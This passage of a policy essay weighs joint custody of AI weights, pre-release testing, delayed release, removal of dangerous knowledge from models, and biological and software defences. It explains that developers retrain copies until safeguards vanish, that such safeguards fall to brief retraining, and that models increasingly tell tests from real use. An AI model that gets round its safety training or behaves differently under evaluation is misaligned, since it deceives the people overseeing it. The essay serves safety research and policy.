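Two custodians can't recover the key, because a curve of this kind can pass through any two points and still have any height at x = 0. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainders after dividing by a large prime, so that two custodians can't rule out any possible key. To require k custodians instead of three, the computer uses a curve whose highest power of x is k − 1.

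How many keys to require depends on how far the custodians can trust one another. Suppose each of five custodians has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of the rest. The chance that at least k are corrupt, and can therefore misuse the model, is

Σ C(5, j) × 0.1^j × 0.9^(5 − j), for every j from k to 5.

Requiring more keys makes misuse less likely but also makes legitimate use easier to block. The last column below assumes that each custodian has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a legitimate request, again independently of the others.

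| Keys needed | Chance of misuse | Chance that refusals block a legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

If all five keys are necessary, any one custodian can stop everyone else from using the model. That might be acceptable for publishing the weights, which nobody can undo, but it would be dangerous if the members urgently needed the model to design a vaccine. They could reasonably require five keys to publish the weights and three to use the model in an emergency. The mathematics alone can't enforce this, because three custodians who rebuild the key can decrypt the file for any purpose. Some other safeguard has to limit what they do next.

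The low figures for misuse also depend heavily on the custodians being independent of one another. If three of the five are close allies who always act together, and that group has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance of misuse when three keys are required rises from 0.9 to 10 per cent. The nine founders in Forethought's scheme are the United States and its partners, so a strong American government might persuade or pressure several of them at once. Including rivals would make collusion less likely but deadlock more likely.

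Thieves could also collect the shares one at a time over years. Custodians can guard against this by regularly issuing new shares of the same key and destroying the old ones, so that a thief has to steal three within one period. None of this helps if somebody kept an unencrypted copy of the weights. A private company that trained the model on its own machines could easily keep one, so joint control has to begin with the training.

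### A locked file and a running model

Encryption can protect a model's weights in storage, but the machines running the model need the decrypted weights in their memory. Whoever controls those machines may be able to copy the weights or give the model tasks that the custodians never approved. Once the custodians had unlocked a model in an American data centre, the American government might no longer need anyone else's key to use it. Cryptographers can in principle run calculations on data that stays divided among several parties, but with a large model this takes many times more computing resources for every answer.

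Forethought proposes putting half of the data centres outside the United States and giving the leaders of every founding country access to a kill switch. If each of the nine founders had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly using the switch, there would be a 61 per cent chance that at least one did. A host government could also send soldiers to disconnect the switches before anyone pressed them.

A more ambitious answer is to build the agreement into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a proposed security processor that could enforce rules agreed between countries. It would be sealed in the same tamper-resistant case as the AI chip. Two blocs that distrusted each other could each make their own version. Every instruction would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed.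 A hidden flaw planted by one bloc would then be useless unless the other had planted the same one.

The weakness is that a thief may have to break only one device to steal a model's weights. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors take apart and test one device in every thousand, chosen at random. If somebody slipped a thousand altered devices into the supply, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one, but if there were only one altered device, the chance would be 0.1 per cent. Aarne and Petrie also suggest watching the factories and assigning devices to customers at random, so that a saboteur could not choose where an altered one went. These checks are much better at stopping a country from secretly assembling enough chips to train a model than at stopping someone from stealing an existing model.

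Custodians also have to control how people use the model. A terrorist doesn't need the weights if the model answers harmful questions through a member's online service. Joint custody still needs the filters and account checks that closed developers use now, and somebody has to decide what to block.

### Spies, poorer countries and outside rivals

Hausenloy and colleagues find the Manhattan Project encouraging because the American military kept it secret for years, although about 130,000 people worked on it. But Klaus Fuchs, a scientist who had joined the project from Britain, passed information about it to the Soviet Union, the government from which secrecy mattered most. Forethought accepts that bringing in more countries could make a project harder to secure. Dividing the key offsets this risk for the stored model file, since one spy gets only one share, but an engineer with access to the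 running model might be able to copy the whole model.

Limiting the membership makes secrets easier to keep but leaves out most of humanity. The nine founding countries in the 2026 scheme have about 9 per cent of the world's population. Forethought calls this unjust but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any real international control. Other countries would receive a share of the profits and a restricted service, but that service could be cut off, as happened to Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026.

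ICT4Peace (2026) wants binding rules only for extreme risks. It argues that these rules won't attract broad support unless the same agreement gives other countries access to AI, by helping them adapt open models and share computing power within their regions. That suggests a sensible division, with shared custody for a few very dangerous models and open release for weaker ones. This division would not satisfy a government that wanted the strongest models for its own defence.

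Countries left out could also build their own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that middle-sized powers develop advanced AI together, as European countries did when they created the aircraft maker Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN. A second project would make it harder for the first to dominate everybody else, but it would also add another set of weights to guard and another competitor with a reason to hurry.

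The most serious outside rival is China, whose laboratories publish most of the best open models. If the United States and its allies restricted their models while Chinese developers kept publishing, an attacker would have to wait only a few months for a similar model. Forethought would invite China to join, though not as a founder, and would forbid unapproved training runs above 10²⁷ operations. China would join a body in which its main rival held most of the votes. The Soviet Union faced a similar prospect in 1946, when most UN members sided with the United States, and it insisted on keeping its veto.

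Even an agreement that included China would become harder to enforce as training became cheaper. Hausenloy and colleagues propose lowering the limit on training runs over time, but this would subject more and more ordinary companies and universities to the limit. Chip controls could at least slow developers who stayed outside the agreement.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt to development rather than shared custody, on the grounds that developers are not on track to keep such a system aligned with human interests. This is a good objection to custody if the main fear is a model that escapes human control, because five honest custodians could all agree in good faith to release a model that none of them could stop. A halt would need nearly the same inspections of outsiders, but it would leave no superintelligent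 model for anyone to steal or fight over.

### What custody does about attacks and tyranny

Shared custody protects against a mass-casualty attack about as well as keeping a model closed in the ordinary way, and it adds a defence against a single corrupt insider or government. It does nothing about models people have already downloaded. It can keep a new ability from attackers for more than a few months only if it includes every developer that could soon match the model, or greatly delays those it leaves out.

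Shared custody could do more than open release to prevent tyranny, because it might cover secret military models, which open release doesn't affect. A treaty placing those models under joint control could keep any one country from having sole use of the best ones. But governments would have to hand over the systems they valued most, and neither superpower was willing to do that with its nuclear program in 1946.

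A treaty of this kind would also protect countries from one another better than it protected citizens from their own governments. Five governments that each wanted to spy on their opponents could approve one another's requests. A dissident in any of the five countries would have no copy of the model and no vote. Forethought's draft includes a promise not to use AI to persecute people, but the promise would work only if other members were willing to enforce it. The members could make such deals harder by giving some of the keys to foreign courts or other bodies that no member government appoints.

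Countries would have to reach any such agreement before one of them is so far ahead that it no longer needs the others. Zaidi and Dafoe find that proposals that normally seem naive can become official policy when a new technology frightens enough people, as happened within a year of Hiroshima. Forethought therefore wants a detailed plan ready for a sudden change in political mood. Its treaty would be temporary, with a permanent one to follow within five years after AGI arrives, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. Intelsat's members made a similar promise to renegotiate. When they did, the Americans accepted a smaller share of the votes, but by then their technological lead was shrinking. A country whose lead in AI was growing would have much less reason to keep such a promise.

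## Testing, delaying and hardening models before their weights are released

A developer can make open release safer without the treaty between rivals that joint custody needs. It can test a model before publishing the weights, delay publication while defenders prepare, or train the model so that it never learns the most dangerous material. Governments could also require any of these measures. They should raise the risk of tyranny less than joint custody or a ban would, because the public would still get most models in the end.

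### Testing the model an attacker could make

A closed developer can test its model more or less as customers will use it, but an open developer has to test the most dangerous model that somebody else could make from its weights. To do this, staff train a private copy until it stops refusing requests, then train it to be as good as possible at hacking or dangerous biology. They measure what the altered copy can do and compare it with other models.

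Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained copies of it to be better at dangerous tasks and tested them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identified no other leading open model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Thinking Machines, an American company, described a partial version in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* in July 2026. It trained copies of its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons and hacking tasks. It also gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk to what existing open models already posed. But it doesn't mention training the copies to be better at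 the dangerous tasks, as OpenAI did, so it may have underestimated how dangerous an attacker could make the models.

Further training can make a model much better at hacking. Z.ai says on its page for *GLM-5.3* that it built the model on the same base as GLM-5.2, entirely through further training, and that hacking ability grew faster than it expected. The score on a test of attacking well-protected software rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only 59 days after publishing the weights of GLM-5.2. Another company with those weights and similar skill, data and computing power might have done the same.

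An amateur with a thousand dollars can't do everything a well-funded expert can, so testers need to say which attacker they are imitating. Zhang finds that developers often leave this vague, and suggests specifying six things: the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Testers would write these down before they began, as medical researchers do with the plan for a drug trial. That would make it harder to choose a conveniently weak attacker after seeing the results.

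The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, points out that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy for everyone. Most attackers therefore don't have to remove the safeguards themselves. A good test has to imitate the most capable group that might do this, even if the typical user couldn't.

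Test results may still be inconclusive. Zhang recounts that in February 2026, even after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic warned that ruling out the next level of danger might soon be difficult or impossible. Leading models are also getting better at distinguishing tests from real use. A rule that allowed only models that developers had proved safe would soon forbid all the most capable ones. But developers would have a reason not to look hard for dangers if the rule allowed every model that nobody had proved dangerous.

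### Where to set the threshold

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would have developers judge which models are too dangerous to publish, without giving them a formula. They would consider what an altered copy could do, who might use it and under what conditions. They would weigh this against how well society could withstand the misuse, which is easier if, for example, companies that make DNA check their orders. Developers would publish models in a green zone, hold back those in a red zone, and release those in the yellow zone between them in stages or only to approved users.

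The threshold for an open model would be lower than for a closed one. If a closed model's safeguards stop 95 per cent of attempted attacks, the model could make each remaining attempt 20 times as likely to succeed as an unguarded open model would, and still lead to no more successful attacks.

The threshold for release depends on society's defences, so a model that is too dangerous to release this year might be acceptable in three years. But published weights spread everywhere, so a developer in a country with good hospitals and secure computers would also have to consider countries that have neither.

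If the threshold were lower for open models, a company could sell access to a model that nobody was allowed to publish. This would protect closed developers against competition from free models, whatever the purpose of the rule. Z.ai is known for its open models, so its support is some evidence that the idea is more than a ploy by closed companies. But Z.ai is also an established company that can afford the tests more easily than a newcomer.

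Exempting weaker models would limit the burden of testing. Amodei, writing for Anthropic, wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". He welcomes industry proposals to exempt less capable models entirely, such as models from startups and universities. That would spare most small developers, but any newcomer that caught up with the leaders would still bear the cost of testing.

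### Who would run the tests

Amodei does not say who would run the tests. Developers know their own models best but want them to pass. Outside firms are more independent, though a developer that chooses its own testers can avoid the strict ones. Government institutes have less reason to please a company. They already test open models, but so far often too late to affect the release. The American institute CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the weights were released.

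Testing an open model thoroughly requires access to its weights, so a government tester would have each new model before the public did and would need to guard its copy as carefully as the developer does. If the tester could also forbid publication, it could block a company it disliked, or demand that developers remove something useful to its opponents, such as help with encryption. To limit such abuse, lawmakers could restrict the tests to a few named dangers, publish the standard for passing, and let a developer go ahead if the tester missed a deadline. The rules of the American review system were still unpublished in mid-October, so it lacked at least one of these protections.

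Amodei thinks the tests would also have to be global, because a dangerous open model is equally dangerous wherever it comes from. If the United States tested only American models, attackers could download a Chinese one, and American developers would lose customers without making anyone much safer. Countries could agree to accept one another's results, but then developers might go to the most lenient tester. Agreeing on a common minimum seems more useful, and there is some basis for it. Bengio and colleagues' July 2026 statement calls managing the misuse of open models a shared international interest and lists pre-release testing for deliberate retraining among the priorities. Its contributors included staff of Alibaba, Huawei, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But agreeing on research is much easier than letting a foreign government block a product.

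Testing reduces the risk of an attack only if a bad result leads somebody to delay or change the model. Its effect on the risk of tyranny depends on whether it also covers closed models. Independent testers might catch somebody preparing to seize power if they examined closed models for secret loyalties, but not if they tested only open ones.

### Delaying release

Dangerous abilities usually appear in closed models first. Defenders then have a preparation window before open models catch up and the abilities become available without safeguards. In July 2026, AISI put this window at 4 to 7 months for hacking. It warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from that figure, so the window for biology may be different.

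In those months, defenders have to use the best closed models to search their software for flaws, write the repairs and get everyone to install them. Installation is slow. If owners repaired 10 per cent of the remaining vulnerable computers each week, 81 per cent would still be vulnerable after two weeks and about 10 per cent after five months.

The window does little to help defenders who can't get the closed model. For this reason, Anthropic's Glasswing project gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Security researchers already do something similar when they tell a software company privately about a flaw and publish the details only after the company has repaired it.

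An open developer can give defenders more time by delaying the release of its weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. It delayed the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, gave selected security partners access in controlled conditions, and offered to scan open-source software for its maintainers. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects.

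Two weeks is enough time to find many flaws but not to repair most computers. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models that hack nearly as well as the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that such warnings may overstate the threat, because Kimi K3 failed on the browser flaws in the British and American test. But when Z.ai ran the same test, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Kimi K3 scored 32.2, so Kimi K3's failure is not very reassuring about GLM-5.3.

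Thinking Machines proposes a longer sequence. Trusted defenders would get access first, then the public would use the model on the company's servers, where staff could watch for misuse. Customers could also retrain the model there without receiving the weights. At each stage, the company would choose the most open option the evidence supported, and it might never publish the weights. It says it hasn't yet worked out what evidence should justify moving to the next stage.

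Giving the weights to a few approved users is riskier than letting them use the model on a server, since any of them could pass on a copy. A developer could keep a small part of the weights on its own machines so that the rest would not work alone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, at least in the small models researchers have studied.

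Delaying a model's release helps much more against hacking than against biological attacks, because developing and distributing a vaccine can take years and a few extra weeks or months would rarely be enough. Defenders against a new germ would need either a far longer delay or a model that never had the dangerous knowledge.

Delaying a release by a few months should barely raise the risk of tyranny, because activists can keep using earlier models. The more serious risk is that governments get the new model first. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that bodies such as NATO's cyber defence centre work with AI safety institutes to learn about new abilities early. An agency with such access might find a flaw in a messaging app and use it to spy on people instead of reporting it. Developers could require everyone with early access to report the flaws they find, and could also give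 early access to people in many countries who maintain widely used software.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Safeguards that developers add after the main training are easy to undo, because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. Developers can instead remove dangerous texts from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers at the University of Oxford, the research group EleutherAI and AISI, tested this by training several models from scratch without texts relevant to biological threats. These models performed as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered data. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

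In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical texts from the training data, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous ones, and also repeatedly pushed the model away from medical knowledge while it learned everything else.

AE Studio, an American company, and Anthropic developed a way to put dangerous knowledge into removable parts, which Amodei mentions as promising for open models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe how it works:

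1. Each layer of the model has a large core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject, such as virology or hacking.
2. When the model trains on ordinary text, the training mainly adjusts the core.
3. When it trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module work together. The training always adjusts the module but adjusts the core only some of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module.
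4. Before publishing the weights, the developer deletes the module.

With four modules, a single training run produces 16 versions of the model, from one with no sensitive knowledge to one with all of it. Filtering would need a separate run for each version. A developer could publish the version without the virology module and let approved vaccine laboratories use the full model on its servers. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a related method for already trained models. It moves dangerous knowledge into newly added parts and removes those parts before release.

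The experiments measured how well each method withstood later retraining. A step is one round of adjustments to the weights, and a token is a word or part of a word.

| Method | Size of model | What it withstood |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards added after training | Various | Only several hundred steps in outside checks, though developers often report thousands |
| Filtered training data | 6.9 billion weights | Substantial resistance to up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens |
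| Filtering plus suppression | 1 billion weights | Over 20 times as much retraining as filtering alone before the model matched an unfiltered one |
| Removable modules | Up to 5 billion weights | About as resistant as filtering, but tested on only 0.5 million tokens |

Three hundred million tokens is about as much text as 2,500 books. The test of removable modules used only one six-hundredth as much, and Roland and colleagues say that a more determined attacker should be able to recover some of the removed knowledge. Developers will inevitably miss some dangerous texts, and the modules handle this better than filtering does. With half of the training data unlabelled, a model without its modules predicted text on the removed subjects about as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through its training, compared with 85 per cent for filtering. The model without its modules was still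 far from ignorant of those subjects, although much of its skill at predicting the text was a general command of the language.

The largest model in these experiments had about a four-hundredth as many weights as Kimi K3, one of the best open models. Both filtering and removable modules became more effective as the models grew, but Roland and colleagues had not tested whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its products and isn't sure it ever will.

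### How hardening could fail

Models trained on filtered data in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when somebody gave it to them, for example through a search tool. An attacker would have to find the right papers first, which experts do better than beginners, so filtering might still stop many amateurs. Nobody has tested how much filtering would hinder a large model with good search tools on a realistic task.

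Filtering training data has also had mixed results. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts the success of *Deep Ignorance* with gpt-oss, where OpenAI found filtering ineffective. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove an entire field of science. It should be less suitable for hacking, because attacking and defending a computer require the same knowledge. GLM-5.3 also became better at hacking partly through practice on tasks, which removing documents would not have prevented.

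Even if a hardened model resists thousands of steps of retraining, that much retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting the right texts might be the bigger obstacle, but researchers don't yet know how big. Only one group has to succeed, since it can then publish its altered copy. The developer also can't repair the copies already in circulation if somebody later discovers a cheaper method. If the chance of such a discovery were 20 per cent a year, it would be 67 per cent over five years. Hardening may therefore be most valuable as another way to gain time, particularly in biology, where defenders need years.

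Dissidents and newspapers have almost no use for knowledge about dangerous germs, so removing it from a model could make attacks less likely without making tyranny more likely. Few other measures in this dispute have that advantage. Removing knowledge of hacking lacks it, because opposition groups need that knowledge to protect themselves from the government's hackers. The company, and perhaps the government, would keep the full model, which is the inequality Howard feared.

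The same methods can remove knowledge of any subject. Roland and colleagues first tried theirs on children's stories, where the topics they could remove included alien encounters. A government could require every developer to remove the history of a massacre or the methods of peaceful protest, and citizens would find it hard to train that knowledge back in. They could still give the model a forbidden book to read, just as an attacker could give it a biology paper.

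Hardening also works only if nearly every leading developer does it. If nine of them remove knowledge of dangerous biology from their models and the tenth publishes an equally capable model without doing so, attackers will download the tenth.

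## Defences that work whoever holds the models

If one careless developer can undo the caution of nine others, some attackers will eventually have a dangerous model, but their attacks could still fail. A virus that spreads poorly in filtered air infects few people, and a hacker with an excellent model achieves little against software without flaws. Good enough defences of this kind could prevent catastrophe without mass surveillance, because nobody would need to know who had which model.

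### Bostrom's principle and Buterin's addition

Bostrom's version of this idea, the principle of differential technological development, is that governments, funders and researchers should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. This can help even if people eventually invent everything possible, because the order of inventions matters. Ideally a protection arrives before the corresponding weapon, or else as soon after it as possible. For example, Bostrom would speed up the development of systems for monitoring disease outbreaks, but hesitate to speed up the development of machines that make DNA.

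Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, built on the principle in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls his philosophy d/acc, or defensive accelerationism, though the "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. His main addition is that a good defence should not require people to hand more power to a central authority. A worldwide network of police cameras would fail this test, though it might count as protective under Bostrom's principle.

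Buterin thinks safety and freedom support each other when defence is easy. If the internet is secure, the police have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers. He also thinks mountains have helped Switzerland survive while leaving so much power to its provinces. This is weak evidence, since Afghanistan is mountainous too. His argument in *d/acc* (2025) is more convincing. He criticises people who spread powerful technology without caring whether it favours defence. They may avoid the dictator they fear today, but constant danger would let somebody else pose as a protector and stay in power permanently.

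In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin discusses the vulnerable world hypothesis and prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to those that "hunt down all the wolves". He is answering a scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons while everybody else's defences barely improve. He objects that if AI can fill the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-best AI should be able to install air filters.

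### Checking orders for DNA

Laboratories often order synthetic DNA by post. A supplier can compare each order with a list of sequences from dangerous germs and toxins, check who the customer is, and refuse or report a suspicious order. These checks work whichever model the customer used for advice.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes DNA screening, previously voluntary, mandatory for much of American biology. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone with federal money for life sciences must buy DNA from certified suppliers, who screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters, verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory may run only jobs that an approved screening program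 has authorised. An institution that violates the policy can lose its federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect only in October 2027.

The US rules on synthetic DNA have large gaps. Privately funded laboratories and individuals are exempt, although bills in both houses of Congress could cover the whole American market. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026) summarises other criticisms from a report in the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that an attacker could divide an order into pieces too short for the rules to cover. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules apply only to new DNA printers, and that scientists can alter germs without ordering DNA at all.

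Voluntary screening performed badly in an FBI-approved test in 2023, when 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to Esvelt's group. The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and for 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad and colleagues, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026).

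If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, about 72 per cent of all suppliers would stop a dangerous order, so an attacker who chose a supplier at random would succeed about 28 per cent of the time. An attacker who knew which suppliers were lax would almost always succeed, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through.

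Screening DNA orders is itself a narrow form of central oversight. A government agency writes the list of forbidden sequences and certifies the suppliers, and the FBI learns about suspicious customers. That gives officials some power over biologists, but almost none over newspapers or opposition parties, which have no reason to order DNA. It gives them much less power than monitoring what everybody asks an AI model would.

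Most of the world's suppliers also need to take part in screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins suggests that the United States could spread screening without a treaty by requiring it of any company selling to Americans.

### Finding and slowing an epidemic

If an attacker releases a germ, early detection gives everyone else more time to respond. PCR, the usual genetic test, finds only sequences its designers already know. Buterin favours reading whatever genetic material is in a sample of air or sewage, which could reveal an unfamiliar virus even if it caused no symptoms for weeks.

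Many countries expanded sewage monitoring during COVID-19, mostly to look for known germs. In 2022 British officials found poliovirus in London's sewage before any doctor reported a case of paralysis, and offered children extra vaccinations. Because sewage mixes the waste of thousands of people, monitoring it reveals much less about each person than a personal test would. Buterin would use cryptography to protect the privacy of people who share data from their personal air testers.

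Cleaning indoor air works against a germ even before anyone has noticed it. Filters and ventilation remove the germ, and ultraviolet lamps can kill it. Buterin estimates that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, fast tests that let people know when to stay at home by a factor of 3, and a general boost to immunity by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these come to a factor of 18.

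An epidemic dies out when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. Without immunity, a measles patient infects about 12 to 18 others, so an 18-fold cut would bring measles to that threshold or below it. But now suppose each measure reaches only half of the occasions on which people infect one another. Better air then prevents 37.5 per cent of infections instead of 75 per cent, testing prevents a third instead of two-thirds, and the immune boost a sixth instead of a third. If these effects are independent, the share of infections that remains is

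0.625 × 0.667 × 0.833 ≈ 0.35.

The total reduction is only about threefold, and measles would still spread rapidly. Halving the coverage loses most of the benefit.

Trials of ultraviolet lamps in schools show both the promise and this difficulty. During a measles outbreak near Philadelphia in 1941, the engineer William Wells and his colleagues found that about 13 per cent of susceptible pupils caught the disease in classrooms with the lamps, against about 54 per cent in classrooms without them, which is the fourfold reduction Buterin hopes for. Later trials elsewhere found smaller effects, probably because children also infected one another on school buses and in other untreated places.

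Installation is the main obstacle. Buterin's charitable fund, Balvi, has paid for air filters and monitoring in India, Sri Lanka and the United States, but these are small projects. In 2023 the engineering society ASHRAE published a standard for controlling airborne germs in buildings, but owners can ignore it unless a local authority adopts it.

Vaccines come later. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's sequence becoming public in January 2020, but it took 326 days from publication for Britain to authorise a vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech. By the end of 2021, about half the world's people had completed a first course. In June 2021, the G7 countries backed a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days in future pandemics. Buterin wants targeted vaccines that people could make locally and that would be available worldwide within a month.

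Suppose scientists identify a germ when 1,000 people have it, and infections double every ten days. After 100 days there are about a million cases, and after 230 days everyone has been infected. If clean air stretched the doubling time to 20 days, there would be about 32,000 cases after 100 days. Slowing the spread early therefore makes a later vaccine much more useful.

### Repairing software and proving it correct

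Software defenders, unlike doctors, can find and remove weaknesses before an attack. Buterin expects that developers will eventually have AI examine every program before release. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each search has a 90 per cent chance of finding any given flaw. One search leaves about ten flaws, enough for an attack. If the searches are independent, the chance that any flaw remains after three is about 10 per cent.

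In practice, a model tends to miss the same flaws each time it searches, so its searches are not independent. An attacker with the same model would probably miss those flaws too, so the main danger is an attacker with a better one. Defenders also have decades of old software to fix, and they have to persuade its owners to install the fixes.

A stricter method is to prove mathematically that a program does what its specification says. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah tested compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions for a machine, and reported more than 325 errors. They found none in the central parts of the compiler CompCert, which have such a proof, after about six years of processor time. But these proofs have taken a lot of work to write. Proving an operating system core called seL4 correct took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code.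 AI that writes proofs should greatly reduce this work.

A proof can't show that the specification was right, and an attacker may go around the verified part or trick a user. Buterin accepts that some flaws will survive because human intentions are hard to specify, and that companies will keep writing careless code where security matters little. His chart of falling error rates, which an AI research tool compiled, is weak evidence for his optimism. But his claim is mainly about small, critical systems, where verified code has an encouraging record.

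### Who gains more from open models

In their July 2026 letter, Nvidia and other companies claim that open models "broaden defensive capability". They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. If many teams can use and examine such models, more of them can find and repair flaws, as happened with open-source software.

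Amodei replied, in a piece published by Anthropic, that the opposite seems at least as likely. In biology, for example, he expects attacks to be quick and defence to take years, as it did even under Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. He wants models tested before release to settle such questions. Those tests can measure how much a model adds to an attack, but not how quickly a country could vaccinate its people.

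In software, a defence can spread much faster. Suppose researchers use AI to find a critical flaw in a program that most websites run. The program's maintainers could publish one repair that would protect every website whose owner installed it. But a criminal with an equally good model might find the flaw first and tell nobody, or news of it might leak before the repair was ready.

Z.ai's models found flaws in open-source projects, which shows that AI can search for flaws on a large scale. But a developer can run such a search without publishing the model's weights, so this is weak evidence that open release helps defenders.

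Britain's NCSC judged that standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it saw that autumn. This suggests that most victims needed to follow that practice more than they needed a better model.

Open weights add most to defence where closed models are unavailable, cost too much or refuse to help. Closed models refused to help Hugging Face in July, and a volunteer who maintains a small program may be unable to pay for a leading one. A large bank gains little defence from open release because it can already use the best closed models legally, while a criminal banned by the developers of closed models gains much more.

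For software, then, the letter's claim is plausible in the long run, provided that defenders look for flaws before attackers do and owners install the fixes. In biology, Amodei is probably right about any defence that begins after an attack. An open model may help design a vaccine, but it can't shorten the time factories and clinics need to make and deliver it. Clean air and DNA screening address his worry better because they can be in place before an attack, though installing them widely will take years.

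### Where defence runs out

Bostrom doubts that protective technology can be a general solution, because some attacks may always be easier to carry out than to defend against. He thinks nuclear weapons may be an example. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass and metal, no known technology would protect a city from the blast.

Buterin calls his arguments speculative and concedes that his biological defences would not cover "mirror life", artificial organisms built from mirror-image molecules that human immune systems might not recognise. He also says that broad protection requires that no single AI controls local authorities, can disable the defences by hacking, or has persuaded the public to give up.

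If defences needed more time to develop, Vitalik Buterin would accept central control over large AI chips. The chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, signed a permit every week. By withholding the permit, the bodies could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Consumer devices would be exempt, and each permit would apply to every chip covered, so the bodies could not single out one user. They could still shut the chips down worldwide, so even d/acc may need some central oversight in an emergency.

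Somebody also has to pay for the defences. Nielsen observes that safety is often a public good, which markets undersupply, and that neither Bostrom nor Buterin has solved this problem. A shop owner who filters the air pays the full cost, but most of the benefit goes to people whom the customers would later have infected. Nielsen suggests taxing AI companies for the harm their models do, including models they release openly. Buterin suggests making equipment owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment and causes a catastrophe, which would encourage them to secure it.

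Defences that work only some of the time can still discourage attackers. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) call this *Deterrence by Resilience* in a Harvard report on biological threats. Punishment does not deter Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, but some of those people might not bother with a weapon that would probably fail.

### How to tell that a defence works

On Bostrom's definition, a period of vulnerability ends when people can affordably keep the weapon from causing unacceptable damage, or can no longer make it. To show that this has happened, testers would have to attack the defence with the best models available and fail. Installing equipment or passing a law is not enough to show it.

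| Defence | Result that would show it had closed the gap |
|---|---|
| DNA screening | Testers who may disguise and divide their orders can't obtain a dangerous sequence from suppliers anywhere |
| Early detection | Monitors find a harmless, unfamiliar test sequence while a real germ would still have infected few people |
| Clean air | Outbreaks of highly contagious diseases die out in whole towns, not only in treated rooms |
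| Vaccines | Most of the world can get doses before a fast-spreading germ reaches them |
| Software | Well-funded teams with months to try can't take control of critical systems |

None of the biological defences meets these standards, and only some small pieces of verified software come close. Testers would also have to repeat the trials whenever a much stronger model appeared, because attackers using it might defeat a system that had resisted earlier attacks.
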